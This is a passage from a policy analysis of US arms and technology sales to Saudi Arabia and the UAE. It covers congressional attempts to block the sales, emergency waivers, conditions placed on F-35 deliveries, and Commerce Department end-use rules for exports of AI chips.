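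The declaration looks more like a way around Menendez's hold than a response to events that May. The 22 transfers included an agreement to make parts for Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, and setting up production in another country is a slow way to meet an immediate threat. Tension with Iran was real that month, however, and four ships had been sabotaged off the Emirati coast less than two weeks before the declaration.

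On 5 June a bipartisan group of seven senators introduced 22 resolutions of disapproval, one for each transfer. Lindsey Graham, a Republican in the group, worried about the precedent of going around "legitimate concerns of Congress", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Arms Sales to the Middle East*. The Senate passed all 22 on 20 June, two by 53–45 and the other 20 together by 51–45. The House took up only three, all concerning guided weapons, and passed them on 17 July, 54 days after Pompeo's declaration. The administration had not been legally required to wait before it signed the sales.

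President Trump vetoed the three resolutions on 24 July, after majorities in both chambers had passed them. Five days later the Senate voted 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 to override the vetoes. Many senators were absent, but an override needed two-thirds of those voting, or 56 to 58 votes, so each attempt fell 11 or 12 votes short and Congress failed to block the sales.

### What the inspector general found in August 2020

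The State Department's inspector general then reviewed the declaration and reported in August 2020 that Pompeo had followed the procedure in the Arms Export Control Act. The report did not evaluate whether the Iranian threats amounted to an emergency, which was the main dispute. Supporters of the sales could truthfully say that Pompeo had acted within the law, mostly because the law requires little for an emergency declaration.

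The report was more critical on civilian harm. It found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the guided munitions or the related legal concerns, or fully put measures in place to reduce them. Menendez had placed his hold over these issues, and the emergency declaration released the weapons before the department had dealt with them.

The inspector general also counted the transfers that were too small to require notice to Congress. Since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 of these involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. They averaged about $2.7 million, and many were probably routine spare parts. Together they were worth more than the 22 emergency transfers that had caused a confrontation between Congress and the President. Senators could not have used a resolution of disapproval against any of them.

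### The other main votes

Since the Yemen war began, the Senate has rejected every major attempt to take up a resolution against a Saudi or Emirati sale, except in 2019. The table gives votes on motions to discharge. The first number in each vote is the count of senators who wanted to take up the resolution.

| Date | Proposed sale | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Guided munitions and related support for Saudi Arabia | 47–53 |
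| December 2020 | Armed drones and munitions for the UAE | 46–50 |
| December 2020 | F-35 fighters for the UAE | 47–49 |
| December 2021 | AMRAAM air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia | 30–67 |
| June 2025 | Chinook helicopters for the UAE | 39–56 |
| March 2026 | Guided bombs and guidance kits for the UAE | No vote; still in committee in August |

The 2017 vote concerned the guidance kits that Obama had withheld and Trump released. The opponents were close to a majority then, and Khashoggi's murder and the emergency declaration helped them win one two years later. In 2020 they were again close, within two or three votes of a majority against a $23 billion package of F-35s and drones. Winning would have gained them little, since Trump was expected to veto any resolution against the package (Al-Monitor, 2020).

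The heavy defeat of the 2021 attempt to block a sale to Saudi Arabia suggests that senators distinguished between weapons. Many who had opposed selling the country bombs were willing to sell it missiles for shooting down drones, and President Biden supported the sale.

The June 2025 debate was only partly about how the UAE used weapons. Senator Chris Murphy's main objection, in the Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge--S.J. Res. 54* (2025), was that an Emirati state-backed firm had put $2 billion through a cryptocurrency business largely owned by the Trump family. Murphy admitted that the resolutions against the Emirati sale and a sale to Qatar were "imperfect vehicles" for this complaint. James Risch, the Republican who led the case for the sales, called the resolutions partisan politics. He pointed out that the UAE had fought alongside American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq and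 had normalised relations with Israel. No Republican voted for either resolution, and five Democrats voted against both.

Senator Chris Van Hollen's 2026 resolution would have blocked the bombs and guidance kits in the UAE's emergency package, according to the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Joint Resolution 158* (2026), but not the air defence equipment that the State Department approved the same day. Policy Soup's bill tracker, *S.J. Res. 158 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026), still listed it in committee in August. In April, the Senate voted 40–59 and 36–63 against taking up resolutions to block two sales to Israel, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026). As of September, a Saudi purchase of F-35s still had to go through congressional review, where Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition.

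### Section 1290 and the missing certifications

Congress had more success getting conditions into law when it attached them to the yearly defence authorisation act. Section 1290 of the act for fiscal year 2019, which Trump signed four days after the school bus strike, required the Secretary of State to submit three certifications over about a year. Each had to state, among other things, whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE were making demonstrable efforts to reduce harm to civilians and taking appropriate steps to relieve the humanitarian crisis in Yemen. If the secretary could not certify this, the Pentagon had to stop refuelling coalition aircraft in flight unless the secretary waived the ban for national security reasons.

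Pompeo submitted the first certification in September 2018, about a month after the school bus strike, stating that both governments were making the required efforts. GAO found that the certification was complete. But the accompanying memo, which the law did not require, did not address every point he had certified, so lawmakers could not fully check his reasoning.

The State Department never submitted the other two certifications, due in February and August 2019, so Congress did not get the further judgements on civilian harm it had asked for. By then the only penalty, a ban on refuelling coalition aircraft, had no practical effect because the United States had already stopped refuelling them. The section would have been much stronger if it had covered weapons or spare parts, though Trump might then have fought harder to keep it out of the bill.

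In 2022 GAO recommended that the department give Congress current information on the same subjects, and the department agreed to continue its regular updates. An update is easier to give than a certification because it does not require the secretary to vouch for the buyer's conduct.

Reporting requirements can still be useful. Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2021 to order the 2022 audit by GAO, which, unlike the State Department, had no interest in protecting a sale. Much of what the public knows about end-use monitoring during the Yemen war comes from that audit.

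### Holds and promises over Sudan

Since 2023, Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that the State Department has accused of genocide. UN experts and journalists have reported that the UAE arms the RSF, which the UAE denies. Several members of Congress have tried to use US arms sales to pressure the UAE to stop arming the group.

Representative Sara Jacobs introduced a bill in 2024 to ban sales to the UAE until the President certified that it was no longer supporting the RSF. In the Senate, Van Hollen introduced a resolution against a sale of rockets to the UAE. In December 2024, he dropped his plan for a vote after the White House told him that the UAE had promised not to send weapons to the RSF.

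By Van Hollen's account, the UAE did not keep its promise. He told the Senate in June 2025 that he had requested a briefing at the end of Biden's term and learned that the US government had determined the UAE was still supplying the group. The intelligence behind that briefing is not public. But the promise, which the White House had passed on, came with no inspections or stated penalty, so the UAE had little reason to stop if it thought the US would keep selling it weapons.

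Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, placed a hold on major arms sales to the UAE to press the same demand. In May 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of new sales to the UAE anyway. According to the Stimson Center, this was the second time that year that the administration had bypassed a hold, after a package for Israel in February. Stimson concluded that the decision signalled acceptance of the UAE's role in Sudan and removed an important check on arms sales generally.

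That second effect could last longer. Holds work only because presidents choose to respect them, and each time a president ignores one without consequences, the next president has less reason to wait. The Senate's 39–56 vote the following month showed that the opponents could not impose consequences.

In August 2026 Van Hollen and 20 other Democratic senators called for an end to arms sales to the UAE as part of a wider response to atrocities in Sudan, according to Common Dreams' *'Words Are Not Enough'* (2026). About two months later the State Department approved the $1 billion sale of rocket guidance to the UAE.

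### Emergency waivers during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On 19 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the emergency waiver for sales to the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan. He used it again on 1 May for sales to Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. The notice in the Congressional Record, copied in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), also covered an upgrade to an earlier sale to Bahrain. Saudi Arabia was not a buyer in either round.

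These are the main sales to Gulf states for which values are public.

| Date | Buyer | Equipment | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | UAE | Missile defence radar, anti-drone system, AMRAAMs, bombs and guidance kits for F-16s | $8.46 billion |
| 19 March | Kuwait | Air and missile defence radars | $8 billion |
| 1 May | Qatar | Patriot resupply and guided rockets | $5 billion |
| 1 May | Kuwait | Command system for air defence | $2.5 billion |
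| 1 May | UAE | Guided rockets | $147.6 million |

The March and May figures add up to about $24 billion, roughly three times the value of the 2019 declaration that Pompeo called a one-time event. The March figures come from Al Defaiya's *U.S. Department of State Approves Four Military Sales to UAE* (2026) and an AFP report carried by Space War, and the May figures come from The Express Tribune (2026). The full total may be higher, because Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* (2026) put the March sales alone at $23 billion.

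The executive branch had a much better case than in 2019. Rubio said in March that the buyers were "currently under attack by Iran", which was true. AFP reported that Iranian strikes had caused deaths and damage in several Gulf countries and forced them to use up a lot of military equipment defending themselves. Most of the money was for air and missile defence. Tiered review and the formal notice together can take 50 to 70 days, and a hold can add months, as Menendez's did. A government running out of interceptors cannot wait for a committee to finish its questions, and a public dispute in Washington might encourage the attacker.

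Slow delivery weakens the case for waiving congressional review. Rep. Gregory Meeks said in a press release from his office, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin* (2026), that only one of the dozen cases in the March declaration contained equipment ready for immediate export. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military interventions, similarly reported that manufacturers often had not yet built the weapons sold under the 2026 waivers. If a radar takes three years to build, a 30-day review adds less than 3 percent to the wait. Signing early can secure an earlier place in the production queue, which is a fair reason to hurry, but weapons that had not been built could not have helped shoot down missiles that spring.

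The case for urgency was even weaker by May because a ceasefire was in place, though Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026) described it as increasingly fragile. Qatar had good reason to restock during the ceasefire, especially with Patriot interceptors, but its need for them did not require the administration to waive review for every sale in the group.

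The bombs for the UAE are the hardest part of the March declaration to defend as an emergency measure. Emirati pilots could have used them against launch sites in Iran, but also elsewhere long after the war. Meeks's concerns about Sudan were also still unanswered. Rubio could have waived review for only the radar and the anti-drone system and given Congress 30 days to consider the bombs.

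## Conditions set before delivery of the F-35

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both tried to buy Lockheed Martin's F-35 stealth fighter. In both cases, American officials worried mainly that China would learn the jet's secrets, and much less about how the buyer would use it. The UAE suspended talks in 2021 after the Biden administration pressed it to limit its ties with China. The State Department approved a sale to Saudi Arabia in 2026, although US intelligence analysts had raised a similar concern about China.

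### Leverage before and after delivery

Before delivery, American officials who doubt a buyer can delay the sale without proving a violation, and a buyer that wants the jet has a reason to resolve their doubts. After delivery, the buyer owns the jet, and officials must detect a breach before they can respond. Some breaches can't be undone. If Chinese sensors recorded how an F-35 looks on radar, China would still have the data after any penalty on the buyer.

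A seller has much less leverage after delivery, as Pakistan's F-16s show. Pakistan had let American staff monitor its newer F-16s around the clock, which is far stricter than the usual inspections. It still moved F-16s to unapproved bases, and the only known penalty was a letter.

An F-35 buyer depends on the United States more than most arms buyers do, even after delivery. It does not receive the jet's source code. Most foreign air forces rely on American laboratories for the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars, and they draw spare parts from a shared pool that the Pentagon manages. The Pentagon's F-35 office said in March 2025 that the jet has no "kill switch". Washington could therefore wear down a foreign F-35 fleet over months by withholding parts and updates, but could not ground it immediately. Withholding them is a serious threat to a government fighting a long air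 war, since heavy flying uses up parts. It does little against espionage, because the damage would already be done.

### What the seller can require

Before it hands over an F-35, the United States can set several kinds of condition:

- **Site security:** the buyer builds secure hangars and planning rooms, and lets in only approved staff.
- **Limits on Chinese equipment and personnel:** the buyer removes Chinese telecoms equipment from networks around the base and keeps Chinese contractors away. A phone mast near a runway could carry sensors that record the jet's signals, and whoever controls the network could track the phones of pilots and mechanics.
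- **Operating restrictions:** the buyer accepts limits on where it bases the jets, where it flies them and which air forces it trains with.
- **Software, parts and upgrades:** the United States keeps control of these and can slow or stop them later.

American inspectors can check a hangar or a phone mast before the first jet leaves the factory, but they can check compliance with operating restrictions only once the buyer is flying the jets. The buyer could also reinstall Chinese equipment after the jets arrive, so inspectors need to recheck even the conditions they have already verified.

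### The Emirati talks

The first Trump administration offered the F-35 to the UAE in 2020, as the UAE was establishing relations with Israel. In *Will Trump sell F-35s to the UAE?*, Gould (2020) wrote that the sale was moving at "breakneck speed" but might slow down in Congress. Gould reported that Trump had said in September he would have "no problem" with the sale despite Israeli objections. In November the State Department notified Congress of up to 50 jets for an estimated $10.4 billion, part of the $23 billion package that senators narrowly failed to block. The two governments signed an agreement just before President Biden took office.

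Biden therefore inherited a signed agreement and had years to set conditions before delivery. His administration let the sale proceed in April 2021 but said it still had to agree with the UAE on Emirati obligations before, during and after delivery. In June, Bloomberg reported that American officials wanted the UAE to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its telecoms network within about four years, before the first jets arrived in 2026 or 2027. Emirati officials replied that they needed more time and an affordable replacement.

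The United States also objected to Chinese construction at a port near Abu Dhabi, which US intelligence agencies suspected was for military use. In December 2021, an adviser to the UAE's president confirmed that the UAE had stopped the work after US complaints, though it disagreed that the site was military. This is the best evidence that the talks changed Emirati conduct, although the UAE had other reasons to accommodate the United States. The change may not have lasted, as the *Washington Post* reported in April 2023, from leaked intelligence documents, that construction had resumed.

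On 14 December 2021 the UAE said it would suspend the F-35 talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a reassessment of costs and benefits. The second reason suggests that the UAE objected to American limits on how it could fly its own jets, as well as to the demands about China. The official added that the talks could reopen.

*Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the UAE sent defence officials to Beijing and Washington within weeks of each other. In September 2024 an Emirati official told Reuters that the UAE did not expect to resume talks with the United States on buying the F-35, whoever won the American presidential election.

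Americans tend to describe the outcome as a refusal. "We told the UAE they're not going to get it," said Charles Wald, a retired US Air Force general, in JINSA's *Ex-General Says Saudis Unlikely to Leak F-35 Tech*. The two accounts are compatible, because a sale can fail without an explicit refusal if the seller sets a condition that the buyer will not accept.

### The Saudi approval

In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that a Pentagon intelligence report had warned that China could acquire F-35 technology through a Saudi sale, according to *US officials raise concerns over Saudi Arabia's bid for F-35 jets* (Ward, 2025). Four days later, on the eve of a visit by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Trump said he would sell the jets anyway: "I am planning on doing it" (Defense Daily, *Trump Says U.S. Will Sell F-35s To Saudi Arabia*).

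The promise did not bind the United States, but it was poor bargaining because Trump made it before announcing any safeguards. Saudi officials could reasonably expect to get the jets without giving up much in return. Jewish Insider reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, demanded that the administration explain to the committee why the sale was in the "vital national interest". Some Republicans were uneasy because Saudi Arabia had not established relations with Israel, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump says US will sell F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2025).

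Saudi Arabia's defence minister lobbied in Washington in July 2026 for a quick decision on the F-35, because the kingdom feared that the November congressional elections would end its chance, according to Semafor's *Saudi defense minister visits Washington to lobby for F-35s*. On 17 September the State Department approved the sale of 48 jets and 49 engines, with communications equipment and spare parts, for an estimated $24.3 billion. Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the sale a significant change in American policy, because Israel is the only Middle Eastern country that has the F-35.

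Intelligence analysts had renewed their warning that same week. Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi* (2026) relayed a report that Pentagon assessments cited Saudi military ties with Beijing and use of Chinese telecoms equipment. A new assessment also examined Chinese personnel and facilities in Saudi Arabia and recommended safeguards, according to The Yeshiva World's *F-35 SECURITY CONCERNS*, a third-hand account of the *New York Times* report. It is unclear whether the administration made any of those safeguards a condition of the sale. In public, it justified the sale on the grounds of Saudi defence, cooperation with American forces and the regional military balance, as quoted in Gulf News' *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia*.

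Wald did not expect the Saudis to give the jet to China. He worried that Chinese intelligence would collect information about it, though he was less worried than some others. Golden Sentry would be a weak defence against that, because an inspector could find all 48 jets in locked hangars without knowing that a Chinese sensor outside the fence had been recording them.

### What Congress did

The sale could go ahead unless Congress blocked it, although press reports described it as needing congressional approval. If the formal notice went to Congress on the day of the announcement, the 30-day review ended on 17 October, about two weeks before the elections that had worried the Saudis.

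Three opponents, Representatives Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross, had written that the first Trump administration removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system. They urged the government to apply the "highest and strictest scrutiny" to Saudi Arabia, which is not in NATO and was deepening its security ties with China.

Congress does not appear to have blocked the sale by early December, though it can still do so by ordinary legislation until delivery. Other Saudi deals were competing for its attention. The day after the F-35 approval, Common Dreams' *Markey, Merkley, and Sanders Lead Charge Against Trump's $5 Billion Saudi Weapons* (2026) covered three senators' campaign against the sale of 10,000 bombs. On 1 December, two of them expected a vote within days on a civilian nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, according to Zengerle's *US senators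 expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Critics of that agreement also complained of weak conditions, because it did not require snap inspections of nuclear plants.

### Why one sale stalled and the other advanced

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Jets and estimated cost | 50 for $10.4 billion | 48 for $24.3 billion |
| Formal relations with Israel at the time of approval | Yes | No |
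| Main worry about China | Huawei equipment and a suspected military site | Military ties, telecoms equipment, Chinese personnel and facilities |
| Known demands about China | Remove Huawei equipment; stop work at the port | Safeguards recommended by analysts; unclear whether adopted |
| Congress | Senate voted 47–49 against taking up a resolution | No known vote to block the sale |
| Position | Talks suspended in December 2021 | Approved in September 2026; no delivery date announced |

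The Emirati sale, like the Saudi one, won State Department approval and survived congressional review. It stalled about a year later, when a different administration tried to settle the detailed conditions. By December 2026 the Saudi sale had got only about as far as the Emirati sale had by the end of 2020, so it is too early to conclude that worry about China blocked the Emirati sale but not the Saudi one.

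However, the United States publicly asked less of Saudi Arabia than of the UAE when it approved the sales. The UAE had agreed to recognise Israel. Biden had considered F-35s for Saudi Arabia only as part of a deal in which it would do the same, but Trump dropped that requirement.

Saudi Arabia's links with China do not explain the softer approach. Kasapoglu's *Saudi F-35 Gambit* traces the military relationship to an early $3.5 billion arms deal, and China is now the kingdom's largest trading partner, according to Michigan Public's *What to know about the F-35 fighter jet that Trump is selling* (2025).

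Trump's desire for the sale is a more likely explanation than the war. He had made arms sales to Saudi Arabia a priority, and nobody in his administration seems to have had both the power and the wish to insist on stricter terms first. The war did give the administration a better argument, since Iran and the Houthis had attacked the kingdom. But Iran had also attacked the UAE, and jets that take years to arrive could not help either country that autumn.

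The UAE expected its first jets five or six years after signing. If Saudi Arabia waits as long, its first F-35 will arrive after Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could demand the removal of Chinese equipment, as Biden did with the UAE. By then Saudi Arabia will probably have paid a large part of the price, and the United States would owe its suppliers termination costs if it cancelled. The successor would therefore have less leverage than Trump had in November 2025, but much more than after delivery.

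### Does refusal work better than later penalties?

Refusing to deliver a weapon is the strongest tool the United States has for protecting its secrets. It works even if inspectors would have missed a leak, and no official has to accuse an ally of breaking a promise. When the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, it kept the jets that Lockheed Martin had already built for Turkey. Turkey therefore had no F-35s for Russia to study with its air defence system there.

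Refusing to supply the aircraft has been less successful at changing what the buyer does. Turkey kept the Russian system, and the UAE stopped work at the port but would not meet the American timetable for removing Huawei equipment. The threat of refusal also works only if the buyer believes it, and Saudi Arabia had little reason to believe it after Trump's public promise.

Buyers can also buy from other countries. Eleven days before the UAE suspended the talks, it ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, according to Jennings in *UAE signs for 80 Rafale F4 combat aircraft*. The UAE needed to replace its ageing French Mirages anyway, so the Rafales were not simply a substitute for the F-35. France did not expect to deliver the first batch until the end of 2026, five years after the order, according to Militarnyi's *UAE Withdraws From Financing Rafale F5 Due to Restricted Access to Technology*.

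France also imposes limits. The UAE reportedly pulled out of a plan to help fund the next version of the Rafale jet, the F5, which Militarnyi attributed to French restrictions on access to technology. The two countries still renewed their defence pact in May 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE, France renew defense pact after Rafale jets controversy* (2026), and reached an F5 deal in October, according to *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal* (Rahman and Rose, 2026).

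Saudi Arabia has had trouble with European suppliers too. German objections over human rights froze a deal for more Eurofighter Typhoons, according to The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026). The UAE has reportedly shown interest in China's J-20, which is a stealth aircraft, unlike the Rafale and the Typhoon. Kasapoglu notes that China strictly limits exports of the J-20 but could quickly lift those limits to score a victory over the United States.

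Buyers can replace an American fighter, but slowly and usually with something less advanced. Refusing a sale can still protect the F-35 from China, since an Emirati Rafale gives China no access to it. But refusal leaves Washington with less control over how the UAE uses its jets. Washington cannot ground a Rafale by withholding American software updates, and American end-use terms would not cover a French jet if the UAE flew it in another war like Yemen's.

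China could still obtain F-35 technology by other routes if the United States refused to sell the jet to a Gulf state. In September 2026, F-35 parts on their way from Australia to the United States ended up in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government reportedly obtained them, according to Representative Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands Answers from Hegseth After China Reportedly Obtains F-35 Parts* (2026). Australia is one of the closest American allies, and no one had proposed refusing it the jet.

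## End-use terms on AI chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

American law treats AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI systems, as "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, not as weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses and polices their export. Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern do not cover them, and the buyer signs no Letter of Offer and Acceptance.

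### Commerce rules instead of arms sales law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs these chip exports, contains no closed list of permitted purposes like the one for weapons. It also gives Congress no 30-day period to block a chip sale to a Gulf state. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) quotes the view that Congress has "limited direct power" because the executive branch grants export licences.

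BIS can write conditions into a licence. If a foreign buyer breaks them, BIS can revoke the licence or put the buyer on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that exporters need special permission to supply. This should be easier than penalising a government under arms sales law, because BIS can act against a company without accusing an allied state of breaking its word. In the Gulf, however, leading AI companies are closely tied to their governments. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, G42's Saudi counterpart.

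Fines fall mainly on exporters. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the Commerce official in charge of enforcement, told Congress that the maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters called this too low and compared it with about $1.2 million per transaction for arms exports. But on those figures, the Commerce maximum is lower only for transactions worth less than about $600,000. A single rack of Nvidia's newest chips costs millions of dollars, so the low maximum fines Peters described are not the main problem with large chip sales.

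### The approvals of November 2025

The US government at first approved chips for the UAE only if American companies such as Oracle would own them. G42 argued that its "gold-standard" security would keep chips away from China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. On 19 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, then among the most advanced AI chips on sale.

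That was a small part of what the two companies wanted. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, Hancock notes. The American partnership with the UAE allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depended on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it does not list them. It says BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that officials were still working out the details when they announced the approvals. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 mentions "strong security conditions" without elaborating.

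The text of the requirements does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether American inspectors may enter these data centres without notice, how often the companies must report, or what would count as a breach. By contrast, DSCA publishes the standard terms for weapons on its website.

Most of the available detail comes from Emirati sources. G42 says it will keep the chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", with physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging, and barriers between users. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a binding agreement on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, and a "Common Operating Picture", a monitoring system that would show American officials in real time which organisations are using the chips.

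It is unclear how much of that system exists. G42's press release on the approval, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, already referred to building on a common operating picture. In February, three months later, G42 announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the framework (The National, 2026), and the embassy's page describes it as a pilot. If the February wording is accurate, American officials approved the chips before the main tool for checking their use was ready. Much less is public about Humain's safeguards.

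### The rule of July 2026

Eight months after the approvals, BIS dropped the licence requirement for many buyers in the UAE. It published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, effective 10 July 2026.

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how freely Americans can export to them. The UAE had been in groups D:3 and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missile technology. BIS moved it from both to A:5, a favoured group that includes India, South Korea and European states. Exports of advanced chips to A:5 countries normally don't need a licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted named recipients.

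| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications "favorably" | Not applicable |
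| All other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless BIS adds the company to the list | Not applicable |

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", a phrase BIS did not define. If they miss the deadline, they must apply to stay on the list like any other company in the UAE. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Pentagon has no stated role in the decision. The criteria include the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

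The final recipient and every end user of a licence-free shipment must be on the list. Listed recipients and end users are still subject to separate rules that forbid unlicensed exports for certain dangerous uses and to certain users. BIS also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company operates. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that exporters must keep checking the parties to a deal and keep records.

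BIS left open whether a company in a third country that rents G42's chips over the internet is an end user that BIS must approve first. The rule relies on an older definition of end user and does not mention remote customers. BIS has traditionally treated rented computing power as a service, not as an export of the chip. If it still does, the list controls who can own chips in the UAE but has little effect on who can use them.

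The rule also does not mention the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of November 2025. Those requirements were conditions of an approval, and G42 no longer needs approval for each purchase. The agreement between the two governments may extend them to new chips, but nothing published confirms this.

BIS explained the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024 and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war against Iran. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's own export controls, and the presence of an American export control officer in the country. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

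Most of these reasons concern the UAE's value as an ally and investor, and only the last two listed in the rule relate to whether it will keep its promises. BIS gave no results from inspections of the chips already delivered. The rule also lifted restrictions on supplying Emirati missile and long-range drone programmes, while members of Congress were accusing the UAE of arming a militia in Sudan.

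### G42's deadline and Humain's licences

G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TNW. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. American ownership would make it easier for US courts and regulators to punish G42 for a breach, but it would not by itself reveal who was behind a customer's account.

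Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule, so Humain still depends on licences. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 for up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the plan involves about 27,000 chips, with the first installations due by the end of the year and a newer generation in 2027. It is unclear whether these chips count towards the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved.

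Humain also has chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. By the end of August, customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" were already using them, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). So the business in Saudi Arabia includes remote customers too.

Saudi Arabia has had an easier path to the F-35 than the UAE, but the UAE is well ahead in getting AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security now has more opportunities to attach conditions in Saudi Arabia, where it can refuse the next licence.

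### How BIS checks end use

BIS officers can visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence, to check that the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to check that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report. Only 54 of them took place before licensing, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment.

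BIS does far more checks than the State Department, which started just over 390 Blue Lantern checks that year, but BIS also handles many more exports. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025 and completed roughly six checks for every 100 applications, though the ratio is imprecise because some checks concern goods that needed no licence. The main text of the annual report gives no figures for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

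Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, did 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, when its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked for money to raise the number to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks each for the year. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number at 11 at the February 2026 hearing where Peters testified. The bureau has since asked to add 40 posts abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*, and 290 enforcement staff in all, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

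BIS officials acknowledge the shortage. Peters told Congress that the bureau's resources were "spread thin", and in July Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1. GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024 but no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

In May, the Commerce Department's inspector general also found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and did not always open an investigation after an unfavourable one (Commerce OIG 2026). That audit covered the enforcement of controls against Russia and Belarus. In June, the inspector general reported that officers check less than 1 percent of the items that Americans export to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG 2026). Neither audit covered the Gulf, but the lack of detailed procedures probably affects checks there as well. GAO found much the same weaknesses in the State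 Department's handling of weapons.

The number of officers may matter less for Gulf data centres than these figures suggest. BIS has to look for ordinary electronics in thousands of warehouses and workshops, but G42 and Humain will keep tens of thousands of chips in a few large buildings, which one officer could visit in a few weeks. But reading a data centre's usage records takes different skills from finding a crate, and BIS may have too few people who can do it.

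### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export and would require exporters to report signs of diversion to BIS. In November 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass it and other chip-control bills, according to Hancock. G42 also plans to include location checks in its monitoring system, Circuit reported in *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

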